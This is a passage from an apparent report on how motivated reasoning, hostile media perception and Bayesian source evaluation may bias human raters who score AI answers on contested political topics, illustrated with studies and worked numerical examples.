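Kahan and colleagues argue that many such judgments add up to a mistaken picture of what scientists in general believe. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that eight of every ten scientists a person hears about say that a risk is serious, and two say that it isn't. Someone who counts 90% of congenial scientists as experts, and 30% of uncongenial ones, will remember different majorities depending on which side is congenial:

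- If the person is inclined to believe in the risk, 7.2 of the eight count as experts and 0.6 of the two, so 92% of the experts appear to agree that the risk is serious.
- If the person is inclined to doubt it, 2.4 of the eight count and 1.8 of the two, so only 57% appear to agree.

The doubter thinks the profession is nearly split, although both people heard from the same scientists. The survey fits this account, since people's beliefs about what most experts think tended to match their own cultural values on the issues studied. But a survey can't show which came first, and some people may hold an opinion because of what they believe experts think.

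### News from an outlet nobody knows

AI answers often cite websites that a rater has never seen, and what little the rater learns about such a site may come from the passage on the screen. Another nationally representative survey experiment tested how people judge an unfamiliar news source from its content. Participants got one of several scripts for the same evening news program, which differed in their slant on the tax deal that President Obama and congressional Republicans reached in December 2010.

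In the script that favored Republicans, a Republican senator gave a friendly live interview, and a fact-checker then called a Democratic senator's figure for the cost of the tax cuts "completely false". In the script that favored Democrats, the Democratic senator gave the live interview.

Participants found the program more credible and less biased when the story fitted their beliefs, which the researchers call a congenial media effect. Readers could also dismiss balanced coverage as biased and less credible. This resembles hostile media perception, where opposed partisans each see the same coverage as slanted against their own side.

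The result could explain why people choose partisan news. They may sincerely want unbiased reporting and think they have found it, because reporting that matches their beliefs looks unbiased to them.

However, the scripts differed in more than their conclusions. They also differed in which politician got more time, and viewers of the Republican-leaning one learned that a particular claim was misleading, which gave them a reason to trust the program for correcting it. The fact-checker also came from PolitiFact, a real organization, so some participants may have been reacting to a name they knew. Kahan and colleagues' test is cleaner because they invented their authors, so participants couldn't recognize the names.

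### How an unwelcome conclusion lowers a source's rating

Psychologists call the process behind these results derogation, meaning that people defend a belief by thinking less of whoever contradicts it. Suppose the Republican rater reads an AI answer that cites a research institute he has never heard of, and the institute reports that background checks reduce gun deaths.

Lord and colleagues suggested that people accept evidence at face value when it fits their beliefs and examine it critically when it doesn't. Edwards and Smith (1996) tested this idea with arguments on disputed issues, including the death penalty. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, thought of more objections to them, and judged them to be weaker.

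Closer reading usually turns up flaws, because almost every study of a social policy has some. States that require background checks differ from other states in many ways, and the institute may not have accounted for all of them. That objection may be sound, but the bias comes from looking for flaws on one side only. The rater probably would not have looked if the institute had found no effect.

The Stanford students' answers seem to show this step happening. They first read a short card with only a study's result and reported how their views had changed. Opponents of the death penalty who read that it deters murder said they had moved 0.4 points in its favor. After reading about the method, the criticisms and the replies, they said the same study had moved them 0.9 points against it. Supporters shifted the opposite way with the other study, from 0.7 points against the death penalty to 0.7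 points for it. However, this part of the experiment did not replicate well. Guess and Coppock's readers reported hardly any movement toward an unwelcome result even before they saw the details, so some people may reject a finding without needing to find a flaw in it.

A rater who finds a flaw in the study may also blame the institute, deciding that it does sloppy work or has an agenda. He may then trust the institute's next report less, even on a subject about which he has no strong views. The evidence for this carry-over is weaker than for the earlier steps. The best evidence is the German experiment that varied a source's earlier reports, and there the effect appeared only for the invented outlet. Trusting a source less after it says something one believes to be false is reasonable to the extent that one has good reasons for that belief.

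People may judge sources by their conclusions partly to protect their sense of who they are. In *When Beliefs Yield*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) had some people first reflect on a value or quality that mattered to them and was unrelated to the dispute. These people were then more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment and more critical of an advocate arguing for their own side on abortion. The exercise should have had no effect if people discounted unwelcome evidence only because it seemed improbable to them.

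### Low ratings and changed minds

Lord and colleagues also claimed that their mixed evidence had pushed the two sides further apart. After reading both studies, supporters reported being 1.5 points more in favor of the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points more against it. Guess and Coppock got the same pattern from the same questions but don't accept the conclusion, because the original experiment had no comparison group. Every student read both studies, so there is no way to tell what effect the evidence had.

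When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received. They also point out that the students in the original study had estimated their own change of mind. They know of no replication that measured people's views before and after and found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, likewise concluded that reading mixed evidence does shift some people from a moderate position to a more extreme one, but infrequently.

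People can call a study poor and still be somewhat persuaded by it. Human ratings of AI answers record only the first of these reactions. If a rater marks down an answer for citing an unwelcome study, that rating trains the reward model to score the answer lower, even if the study left the rater a little less sure of his own view.

The same distinction helps with a long dispute over Kahan's work. The strong form of his position, given in the *Key Insight* statement from his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, is that ordinary members of the public won't recognize scientific evidence as settled unless doing so is compatible with their cultural identities. A group of climate communication researchers who criticize his work take this to imply that telling people about a scientific consensus will drive them further apart, which they say mostly hasn't happened.

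The critics favor the gateway belief model, which holds that learning that scientists agree about climate change raises people's estimate of the agreement. In this model, a higher estimate makes people more likely to accept that climate change is real, caused by humans and worrying, and that in turn raises their support for action. In the critics' experiment with 1,104 Americans, a short message about the consensus raised people's estimates of it by 12.8 points.

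Kahan doesn't dispute that first step, but after reanalyzing their data he argued that the model's later steps are only correlations. People who had read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their own beliefs about climate change or in their support for action.

His critics reply that he should have compared how much each person changed, since they had asked everyone the same questions before and after. By that measure, 40% of those who read the message were above the median change in support for action, against 21% of the control group. For worry, the figures were 49% and 32%. On that test, the message made no significant difference to whether people believed that climate change is happening (45% against 39%). The critics also report that every effect was significant in a larger, nationally representative replication. According to them, Kahan answered that the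 sample was too large, presumably because a big enough sample makes even trivial differences significant.

The evidence on polarization better supports the critics. One experiment found that a consensus message backfired among Americans with extreme free-market views, but a later one with a larger American sample found no backfire, and the message partly offset the influence of those views. The critics accept that messages may still backfire among some people with extremely motivated beliefs.

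None of this contradicts the experiment with the invented scientists, because a consensus message describes a whole profession and gives the reader no particular person to reject. Kahan and colleagues' participants saw one man's credentials and conclusion, which is much closer to what a rater sees when an AI answer on a contested topic relies on a named expert.

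## Seeing hostile bias in neutral coverage

Partisans object to sources that reach an unwelcome conclusion, but opposing groups also both complain about coverage that backs neither side. This second pattern is called hostile media perception, or the hostile media effect.

Seeing hostile bias in neutral coverage seems to contradict the death-penalty experiment, in which students on both sides found support for their own view in the same mixed evidence. Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who worked on that experiment, studied the apparent exception with Robert Vallone. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper argue that the same biased reading of evidence leads to both results.

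### Six news reports on the Beirut massacre

Three days before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters. Most (66%) thought the media had been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it went against the candidate they preferred. These voters had followed different coverage, so after the election the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate particular articles. This time they found no general tendency to see hostile bias, perhaps because few participants still cared about the race.

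They found a more heated issue in September 1982, when a Lebanese Christian militia killed civilians in Sabra and Chatilla, two refugee camps in Beirut. Israel's army had just moved into West Beirut, and people disagreed about how much Israel was to blame. Within six weeks, the researchers recruited 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%.

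All the students watched the same 36 minutes of television news, made up of six segments from the three national networks, and then filled in a questionnaire:

| Judgment | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = strongly biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = strongly biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
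| References to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Each side thought the reports were biased against it and blamed the editors' own views. Students who considered themselves better informed tended to see more bias, with a correlation between self-rated knowledge and perceived hostility of 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students. Recruiting raters who know a contested topic well may therefore make this problem worse. However, knowledge and emotional involvement were closely linked, and the study can't fully separate their effects.

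The study also doesn't establish that the coverage was fair, because Vallone and colleagues had no objective measure of fairness. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every question, but the researchers warn against concluding that the pro-Israeli students were right. American opinion generally favored Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realizing it. Neutral students who rated their own knowledge as high as a typical partisan's also placed the coverage about midway between the two sides.

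### Three explanations

Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart (2004) discuss three processes that could make partisans see hostile bias. Suppose an AI answer tells the Democrat and the Republican in the gun-control case that states with background checks have fewer gun deaths, but that researchers can't rule out other causes.

In selective recall, people mostly remember what counted against their side. The Republican remembers the lower death rate, and the Democrat remembers the doubt about its cause. To look for this, Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken (1994), in *The Causes of Hostile Media Judgments*, showed television coverage of abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to people on both sides of each issue, then tested their memory and asked them about bias. Selective recall is probably not the main cause, because several studies found that partisans could see a report as hostile even when they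 better remembered the parts that favored their side.

In selective categorization, people remember the same sentence but disagree about which side it helps. The Republican takes the sentence about other causes as an ordinary caveat, and the Democrat takes it as an attack on gun laws. The Stanford students' disagreement about how many references were favorable could reflect either selective categorization or selective recall, because they were answering from memory. Schmitt and colleagues compared the three processes among supporters and opponents of genetically modified food. They found signs of selective categorization and different standards, but only selective categorization explained the hostile perceptions.

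In the different standards explanation, people agree about what a report contains but disagree about what a fair report would contain. A Democrat who believes that nearly all the good evidence supports background checks may consider a report slanted if it gives both sides equal weight. This judgment can be correct, because equal weight misrepresents evidence that mostly supports one side.

Vallone and colleagues found stronger evidence than Schmitt and colleagues did that partisans judge coverage by different standards. Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students' ratings of bias still differed significantly after adjusting for how favorable each student thought the content was. Students who perceived the same mix of favorable and unfavorable material therefore disagreed about whether it was fair.

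### Coverage that does lean

The Stanford result shows the absolute form of the effect, in which the two sides think the coverage leans in opposite directions. In the relative form, the coverage does lean, and both sides may notice, but the side it favors sees it as less favorable than the other side does. Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, describe the relative form as partisans judging the bias of slanted news differently depending on which side it favors.

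On a 9-point scale where 5 is fair and 9 strongly favors gun control, for instance, Democrats might give an editorial that supports background checks a 6 while Republicans give it an 8. Both groups notice the slant, but Democrats think it is slight. The absolute form can lower the scores of fair answers, while the relative form can let a slanted answer get a good score from the side it favors.

Rewriting a slanted text can change how the other side judges it. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) recruited 179 Republicans to read ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. A language model had replaced emotive words in some headlines with milder synonyms, but this did not change how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or how willing readers were to consider their point of view. In a second experiment, the model changed how the headlines framed the issue,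 and conservatives' ratings rose on all three measures without a backlash from liberals.

Feroz and Kunst asked whether perceived bias comes from the text or from the reader's political identity. Their second experiment shows that the text matters. But the headlines in that experiment were slanted to begin with, so we can't tell from the result whether rewording a fair text would stop both sides from seeing it as hostile.

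### The size of the effect

In 2011, Hansen and Kim combined 34 studies and found an average correlation of 0.296 between which side people were on and the bias they perceived (95% confidence interval 0.223 to 0.367). This is a moderate effect, equivalent to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between the two sides' ratings. The effect was larger among people who were more involved in the topic, but it also appeared among those who were not very involved. Hansen and Kim found no evidence that it differed between newspapers and other media, or between surveys and experiments.

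Krismer's *The Hostile Media Effect* (2020), a preregistered meta-analysis for a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, criticizes the statistical methods and choice of studies behind the earlier estimate. Some of those studies were surveys about news coverage in general, which can't show that two people judged the same report differently. Krismer included only experiments that gave both sides the same material and asked which way it leaned. Across 46 comparisons from 23 studies, the two sides' ratings differed by an average of 0.67 standard deviations (0.42 to 0.93), close to the earlier estimate.

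If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that about 68% of the time, a randomly chosen Democrat would see a report as more favorable to Republicans than a randomly chosen Republican would. With no hostile media effect, the figure would be 50%.

The average doesn't predict individual cases well, because about 80% of the variation in the results came from differences between studies. The Stanford experiment had the largest gap, at 2.24 standard deviations, while a few comparisons showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. The effect shrank by about 0.06 standard deviations with each later year of publication. One possible reason is that early researchers chose unusually heated issues, but Krismer's data can't confirm this.

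Krismer found that involvement made no significant difference. The average gap was 0.62 in studies that kept only people with strong views, and 0.81 in the others. The gap was 0.83 for the absolute form and 0.35 for the relative form, which was not a significant difference either. That comparison is hard to interpret because Krismer classified a result as absolute if the scale's midpoint fell between the two sides' averages, which is more likely when the gap is large.

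The size of a text's audience may matter too. In 2004, Gunther and Schmitt showed people the same text about genetically modified food as either a newspaper story or a student essay. By Krismer's calculation, the two sides' ratings differed by 0.81 standard deviations for the newspaper story and 0.12 for the essay. Gunther and Schmitt argued that partisans see more hostility in a mass medium because they worry about its effect on other people. This could also explain why the students in the death-penalty experiment, who read academic studies, did not see the evidence as hostile.

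Across all the studies, the average gap was 0.71 for texts with a wide audience and 0.20 for texts with a narrow one. Only five comparisons had a narrow audience, and the difference between the two averages was not significant (p = 0.07). A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, like an essay, so it might provoke less suspicion than a news report. But a rater who knows that millions of people use the chatbot might judge its answer more like a broadcast.

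In *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022) report two preregistered experiments, with 817 and 819 people, that varied the source and content of news. These changes affected how biased people thought the news was, but not whether they intended to share it.

### What a low score for balance means

Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate the lean of three AI answers about background checks, from −4 (strongly toward the Democrats' side) to +4 (strongly toward the Republicans' side). Each rater sees every answer as 1.5 points more favorable to the other side than it is. They also score each answer's fairness out of 5, taking off a point for each point of lean they see in either direction.

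| Answer | True lean | Lean Democrats see | Lean Republicans see | Democrats' fairness score | Republicans' fairness score | Average fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Slightly pro-Democratic | −1 | +0.5 | −2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Strongly pro-Democratic | −2.5 | −1 | −4 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The balanced answer loses 1.5 points because raters perceive a slant that isn't there. An equally balanced answer about where goats come from would score 5, because nobody takes sides on that question. A developer comparing the two scores might wrongly conclude that the chatbot was less fair about guns.

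The slightly slanted answer gets the same average as the balanced one, because Democrats give it one point more and Republicans give it one point less. The averages match whenever the answer's true lean is smaller than the raters' shift of 1.5 points. Both sides would complain about the slightly slanted answer too, so complaints from both sides don't show that coverage is balanced, though journalists sometimes take them as a sign that it is.

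The ratings of lean are more useful than the fairness scores. Averaging the two sides' ratings gives the true lean, which is 0 for the balanced answer and (0.5 − 2.5) / 2 = −1 for the slightly slanted one. Half the gap between the two sides' ratings gives the raters' shift, (0.5 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.5.

Averaging the two sides' ratings only works if both sides shift by the same amount, which researchers usually can't check. In the Stanford experiment, the midpoint of the two sides' ratings was (2.9 + 6.7) / 2 = 4.8, almost exactly fair. The neutral students' average was 3.8. If that average was right, the pro-Israeli students were off by 0.9 points and the pro-Arab students by 2.9.

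The average rating also depends on how many raters are on each side. The Stanford sample had 68 pro-Israeli students and 27 pro-Arab students. Averaging all 95 ratings gives 4.0, while weighting the two groups equally gives 4.8. The same coverage would look more hostile to Israel because more of the raters were pro-Israeli.

### News with an AI byline

People might be less suspicious of an author who seems to have no politics. Cloudy, Banks and Bowman tested this in *The Str(AI)ght Scoop* (2021) and found that readers perceived less hostile bias in a news story when they were told an AI had written it. They attributed this to the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people.

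Another experiment, *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, partly supports this. Participants saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones but liked and trusted the human journalists more. An AI byline could therefore raise an article's balance score but lower its overall rating, and reward models usually learn from overall preferences.

People comparing two chatbots' answers know that an AI wrote both, so AI authorship can't give either one an advantage, but the chatbots might still seem to differ politically. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, set up one chatbot to search left-leaning outlets and another to search right-leaning ones, and told each to reflect the matching viewpoint. Colored badges showed the political leaning of every source the chatbots cited.

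In two experiments by He and colleagues, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines before and after asking chatbots to check them. The chatbots changed people's trust even when the chatbots' politics differed from the user's. The political difference mattered mainly for true headlines far from the user's views, where a chatbot with distant politics raised trust less. The experiments measured trust in the headlines, so they don't show whether people thought the chatbots were fair.

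## Bias or reasonable inference

If a stranger says that Paris is in Spain, it is reasonable to trust the stranger's knowledge of geography less. The Stanford students who gave a lower rating to a death penalty study that contradicted their views may have been making the same kind of inference.

### Marking down a source that contradicts you

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a reader's existing beliefs can reasonably affect her trust in a source. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that background checks reduce gun deaths. She comes across an unfamiliar outlet and thinks it is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, or unreliable, meaning right half the time. The outlet reports that background checks don't reduce gun deaths.

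A reliable outlet could publish this because the claim is true and the outlet made a mistake (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or because the claim is false and the outlet got the story right (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). That makes 0.26 in total. A coin-flipper would publish it with probability 0.5. The reader's new estimate is therefore:

P(reliable | denial) = (0.5 × 0.26) / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.13 / 0.38 ≈ 0.34

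Her trust in the outlet falls from 50% to 34%. If the outlet had agreed with her, 0.74 would replace 0.26 in the formula, and her trust would rise to 0.37 / 0.62, or about 60%. Wishful thinking plays no part in either change. The same calculation for readers with other starting beliefs gives:

| Belief in the claim beforehand | Trust in outlet after it denies the claim | Trust in outlet after it affirms the claim | Belief in the claim after a denial |
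|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 34% | 60% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 20% | 60% | 34% | 10% |

The first reader trusts the outlet less after its denial, but her confidence in the claim still falls from 80% to 63%. Guess and Coppock's readers likewise rated unwelcome studies poorly but were somewhat persuaded by them. The reader with no opinion learns nothing about the outlet's reliability, because on a 50-50 question a reliable outlet and one that guesses at random are equally likely to report either answer.

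The gap widens with more reports. If the outlet contradicts the first reader on three separate questions, and she was 80% sure of her answer to each, she should put the chance that it is reliable at 12%. A reader who was 80% sure of the opposite answers should put it at 76%. Both can reach these estimates without caring about the outlet's politics.

The formula justifies how a reader revises a belief, but not the belief they started with. A reader who became 80% sure by reading only one side's articles will apply the formula correctly, but to a poorly supported starting belief.

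### How small errors become large gaps in trust

The economists Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Distrust in experts and the origins of disagreement*, model people who learn about facts and sources at the same time, as this reader does. They propose that people follow Bayes' rule except for one small mistake, which they call double-dipping. People use what an expert says to revise their opinion of the expert, then use that revised opinion to decide how much weight the same statement deserves.

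In the example, a double-dipping reader first cuts her trust in the outlet to 34%, then weighs the denial as if she had never trusted the outlet more than that. Her belief in the claim falls only to 70%, when it should fall to 63%.

Double-dipping also makes the order of reports matter. Suppose one unknown outlet affirms the claim and another denies it. The two reports cancel out, so a reader who follows Bayes' rule ends where she began, at 80%, whichever she reads first. A reader who double-dips with each outlet in turn ends at 88% if the affirming report comes first and at 86% if it comes second. Cheng and Hsiaw argue that double-dipping explains why people who disagree about the facts often disagree about the experts as well.

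In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025) trace the error to the reasoning people use to check their sources. People in their model don't know how accurate each source is, so they compare its reports with their own conclusions from introspection or direct experience. Small biases in that reasoning can cause large ideological differences in trust.

Suppose a reader checks two outlets against her own answers to 100 questions, and she is 80% sure of each answer. She agrees with one outlet 65 times and with the other 60 times. A slight political lean in her answers could account for the five extra agreements. If she starts out thinking that each outlet is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time, she should conclude that the first outlet is 93% likely to be the reliable kind and the second only 7%. The example exaggerates the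 effect, since real outlets come in more than two grades, but it shows how many small comparisons can add up to a large difference in trust.

Gentzkow and colleagues also find that disagreements in their model can be about as large when people see diverse sources as when they see only sources from their own side. An AI answer that cites a mix of outlets might therefore do little to reduce raters' disagreement about those outlets. Both models show what could happen if people reason in these ways, but neither is evidence that raters do.

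### What the standard experiments can prove

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants, including the original death-penalty study. Participants judged nearly identical information that either suited their politics or didn't. They rated information that suited their politics more favorably, with an average correlation of 0.245, or about half a standard deviation. The effect was nearly the same in the 27 experiments that changed the source (0.251) as in the 24 that changed the content (0.236). It was smaller in unpublished experiments (0.139) than in published ones (0.266), so the average may be somewhat high.

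Baron and Jost (2019) argued in *False Equivalence* that these experiments may not be evidence of bias. They wrote that it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs", so the results could reflect ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

Ditto et al. (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied that Bayes' rule tells people how to combine their prior beliefs with new evidence, but not how to judge the strength of that evidence. They argued that people who accept evidence only when it fits their beliefs can never discover that they are wrong. For this reason, the meta-analysis left out experiments that only measured people's opinions on an issue after reading, and kept those that asked about the information itself. They added that psychologists accept the same design as evidence of sexism when people give the same essay a lower mark under a woman's name.

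Their reply works better for a study's methods than for a source's reliability. A reader who can see a study's method can judge whether it compared enough states without knowing what it found. But she has to infer an outlet's error rate, and as the worked example shows, the plausibility of its reports is legitimate evidence about that rate. Koehler's graduate students fit this distinction, since their beliefs affected their general verdicts on a report more than their answers to narrow questions about its method. This isn't proof, because general verdicts are also easier to distort to suit one's wishes.

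The comparison with sexism is also weak when the label is a publisher's name. A writer's sex is irrelevant to the quality of an essay, but a publisher's record is some evidence about the quality of what it publishes. A matched experiment requires the detail it changes to be irrelevant to the judgment, and neither the name of a publisher with a known record nor an implausible conclusion is fully irrelevant.

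### A test that removes prior beliefs

Experiments like these can't separate party loyalty from prior belief, because both push ratings in the same direction. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, cites a 2020 article by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand. According to its subtitle, the usual designs often undermine causal inference about this kind of reasoning. Thaler avoided the problem by giving people a message that, by their own account, was as likely to be true as false.

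One of his questions gave the US murder and manslaughter rate (54 per million people) in 2008, just before Barack Obama took office, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave the median of their beliefs, the number they thought the correct answer was equally likely to be above or below. A message then told them that the answer was either greater or less than their guess. The computer chose the sender at random from True News, whose messages were always true, and Fake News, whose messages were always false. Participants weren't told which one had sent the message, and had to estimate the chance that it was True News.

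Suppose a Republican guesses 60, and the message says that the answer is greater. He has just said that a greater answer is a 50-50 matter, so by his own reckoning True News and Fake News were equally likely to send him this message. He is in the position of the reader in the middle row of the table, who learns nothing about the outlet. A message saying "less" would be equally uninformative. If he trusts "greater" more than "less", his prior belief about the murder rate can't be the reason, but a wish to think that crime rose under a Democratic president could be. (The correct answer was 53.)

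According to Thaler's 2022 manuscript, he ran the experiment in June 2018 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He analyzed answers from 897 Americans who passed his attention checks and preferred one party, with 627 preferring the Democrats and 270 the Republicans. Besides crime, the political questions covered refugees, gun laws, climate change, racial discrimination, upward mobility, gender and math grades, media bias, and how well each party's supporters had done on the quiz. Accurate estimates raised a participant's chance of winning a $10 bonus.

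Thaler's participants thought a message favoring their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than a message against it, roughly 62% versus 53%. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics. Compared with messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, participants rated messages favoring their party 3.7 points more likely to come from True News and messages against it 4.8 points less likely. The gap between the two kinds of political message was about 4 points for people who rated the parties almost equally, and Thaler estimates it would reach 14 points for someone who gave one party 100 out of 100 and the other zero.

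Participants also rated Fake News as 6 points more likely to be true than True News on political topics. Their wrong guesses tended to lean in the direction their politics favored, and when they did, the Fake News message always pointed further in that direction.

Thaler considered several other explanations, including that some people might have cheered for their party without believing what they said. But people who did this when judging the source would also have done it in their first guess, so they would have had no reason to move further. Participants who gave a second guess after the message did move more often in their party's direction. Others might have misunderstood the idea of a median, but the gap was similar among people whose stated ranges were symmetrical around their guesses.

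It is harder to rule out that people guessed hastily, thought again when the message appeared, and remembered more arguments for their own side. Participants spent about as long on congenial messages as on uncongenial ones, which is evidence against this explanation but not conclusive. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with a new sample and a preregistered plan, and the main results held.

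The experiment gives good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, separately from prior beliefs. Earlier experiments that gave people partly informative news had conflicting results on this, and some researchers argue that lazy thinking matters more. But the 9 points don't measure how much of the penalty for Fox's or CNN's name is bias, because Thaler's two sources had no history or politics and his messages contained no arguments. Real outlets might provoke stronger loyalties, and an article full of evidence might reduce their influence.

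### Hard questions and strong opinions

Motivated judgments may be more common when facts are difficult to check. In a working paper, *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave a 16-question news quiz to 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom. Its political questions covered immigration, climate change, inequality, and a mix of science and public health, and participants also gave their opinions on each topic. Within each topic, half the correct answers suited each side, so people who always chose the answer they liked would score the same whatever their politics.

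People got 40.5% of the questions right when the correct answer went against their opinions, and about 18 percentage points more when it agreed with them. Cefala and colleagues compare this with smaller effects in earlier studies that asked easier questions, and conclude that harder topics lead to more motivated reasoning. This evidence is indirect, because the earlier studies also differed in their participants and methods.

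Reasonable guessing may also account for a good part of the 18 points. Every question had two possible answers, and the average score was 8.1 out of 16, about what chance would produce. Someone who has no idea whether a statistic on immigration is real can only judge whether it sounds right, which depends on what they already believe. Cefala and colleagues say that a preference for welcome answers and a biased prior belief have the same effects in their model, and they don't try to separate the two.

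Their second round gives clearer evidence of a mistake. Participants took the quiz again with a report on each question, knowing that the reports were right 75% of the time. Anyone who copied the reports would have scored about 12 on average, but participants averaged 9.3. They gave their own answers too much weight, and those who had most overestimated their first scores tended to revise less. Participants were also less willing to give up a contradicted answer if it suited their opinions.

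Intelligence and education did not stop people's opinions from influencing their answers. People who did better on a reasoning test, or had more education, answered more questions correctly, including those whose answers they disliked. But on the science questions, opinions influenced better-educated people's answers more, possibly because, as Cefala and colleagues found, they held stronger opinions on those topics. Overall, opinions had less influence on the answers of people who trusted institutions more.

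### Whether left and right are equally biased

Ditto and colleagues mainly asked whether conservatives are more biased than liberals, as some psychologists had argued from research linking conservatism with rigid thinking. They found almost no difference. The average correlation was 0.235 among liberals and 0.255 among conservatives, and the estimated difference within studies was 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.038).

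Baron and Jost object that the experiments can't support that conclusion, because researchers chose their topics for other purposes and in ways that avoided differences between the sides. Ditto et al. accept that most of the experiments weren't designed to compare liberals with conservatives, but see this as an advantage because the researchers had no stake in the answer. They also point out that psychologists are mostly liberal and might just as easily have picked topics that hide liberal bias. They doubt that anyone could define a representative sample of political topics.

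The dispute is partly about what "equally biased" should mean. Testing both sides on topics they care about equally is a fair way to compare their general tendencies. But it can't show which side is more biased in the mix of news people actually read, where one party may have more at stake in a particular set of facts.

The difference between liberals and conservatives also varies a lot around the average. Ditto and colleagues expected the true difference in most studies to fall between −0.175 (liberals more biased) and 0.175 (conservatives more biased). In one of their three studies on gun control, liberals favored congenial information (0.270) while conservatives favored uncongenial information (−0.248). In the other two, conservatives were more biased than liberals, at 0.538 against 0.325 and at 0.352 against 0.072. A developer who has raters compare answers about background checks can't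 assume that liberal and conservative biases will cancel out.

Later evidence doesn't settle the question. Thaler saw hints that participants who preferred the Democrats engaged in more motivated reasoning, but suspected this was due to his sample, since only 76% of its Republicans approved of President Trump, compared with 87% in a Gallup poll at the time. In the 2020 NewsLens trial, Democrats penalized uncongenial outlets more than Republicans did, but most of the readers had degrees.

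Equal bias would not guarantee equal accuracy either. An article on conservatives and political misperceptions on the website Brewminate raises the possibility that the falsehoods getting the most attention favor conservatives. If so, bias would lead conservatives to accept those falsehoods and liberals to reject them, so the two groups would hold different numbers of false beliefs even if they were equally biased.

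### What each account predicts for AI ratings

Suppose the Democrat and the Republican compare two AI answers about background checks. One cites an unfamiliar institute that finds fewer gun deaths, and the other cites another unfamiliar institute that finds no effect. The Democrat starts out 80% sure that the laws work and the Republican 20% sure, and both think each institute has an even chance of being reliable. After seeing both reports, the Democrat should conclude by Bayes' rule that the first institute is 55% likely to be reliable and the second 26%. The Republican should reach the same figures with the institutes swapped. They vote for different answers, although neither has reasoned badly or favored a party.

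Motivated raters would cast the same votes, so telling the accounts apart requires other evidence:

| Account | Why two raters judge the same source differently | What else to expect in AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with different prior beliefs | The source's claim seems plausible to one rater and not to the other | No gap on questions where the raters have no opinion, and a small one for outlets whose record they know well |
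| Double-dipping (Cheng and Hsiaw) | Raters count the same report against both the source and its claim | Ratings depend on which answer the rater reads first |
| Slightly biased checking (Gentzkow and colleagues) | Raters test sources against reasoning that leans a little | Gaps in trust that grow with experience, even if answers cite a mix of outlets |
| Motivated reasoning (Thaler) | Raters want the claim to be true or false | A gap that remains on 50-50 questions and widens with partisanship |

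These accounts can all be true at once. Thaler's participants showed a gap even though they earned more for accurate answers, and people with different prior beliefs would still disagree without partisan motives.

The Bayesian account predicts that one passage will do little to change a reader's trust in an outlet with an established record. If the first reader were already 95% sure that an outlet was reliable, one denial would lower her trust only to 91%. Raters who follow Bayes' rule should therefore disagree most about obscure websites, think tanks and experts, because a single passage is much of the evidence they have about those sources.

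A developer also needs to know whether ratings favor the more accurate source, and good reasoning by the rater doesn't guarantee that. Suppose background checks do reduce gun deaths, and the Republican, who still gives that a 20% chance, reads one report from each of many unfamiliar outlets. The reliable outlets will usually report that the laws work, and he will rate them lower for it. On average, he will give the reliable outlets a 37% chance of being reliable and the coin-flippers a 47% chance. He has applied Bayes' rule correctly each time, but his ratings would still train a reward model to prefer the worse outlets.

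## How partisans rate AI answers on contested topics

The Republican in that example judged outlets, but raters who compare AI answers judge whole texts. An answer about background checks can argue for the laws, argue against them or give both sides, whichever sources it cites. Several recent experiments measure how much Americans reward an AI system for taking their side.

### Maximum equal approval

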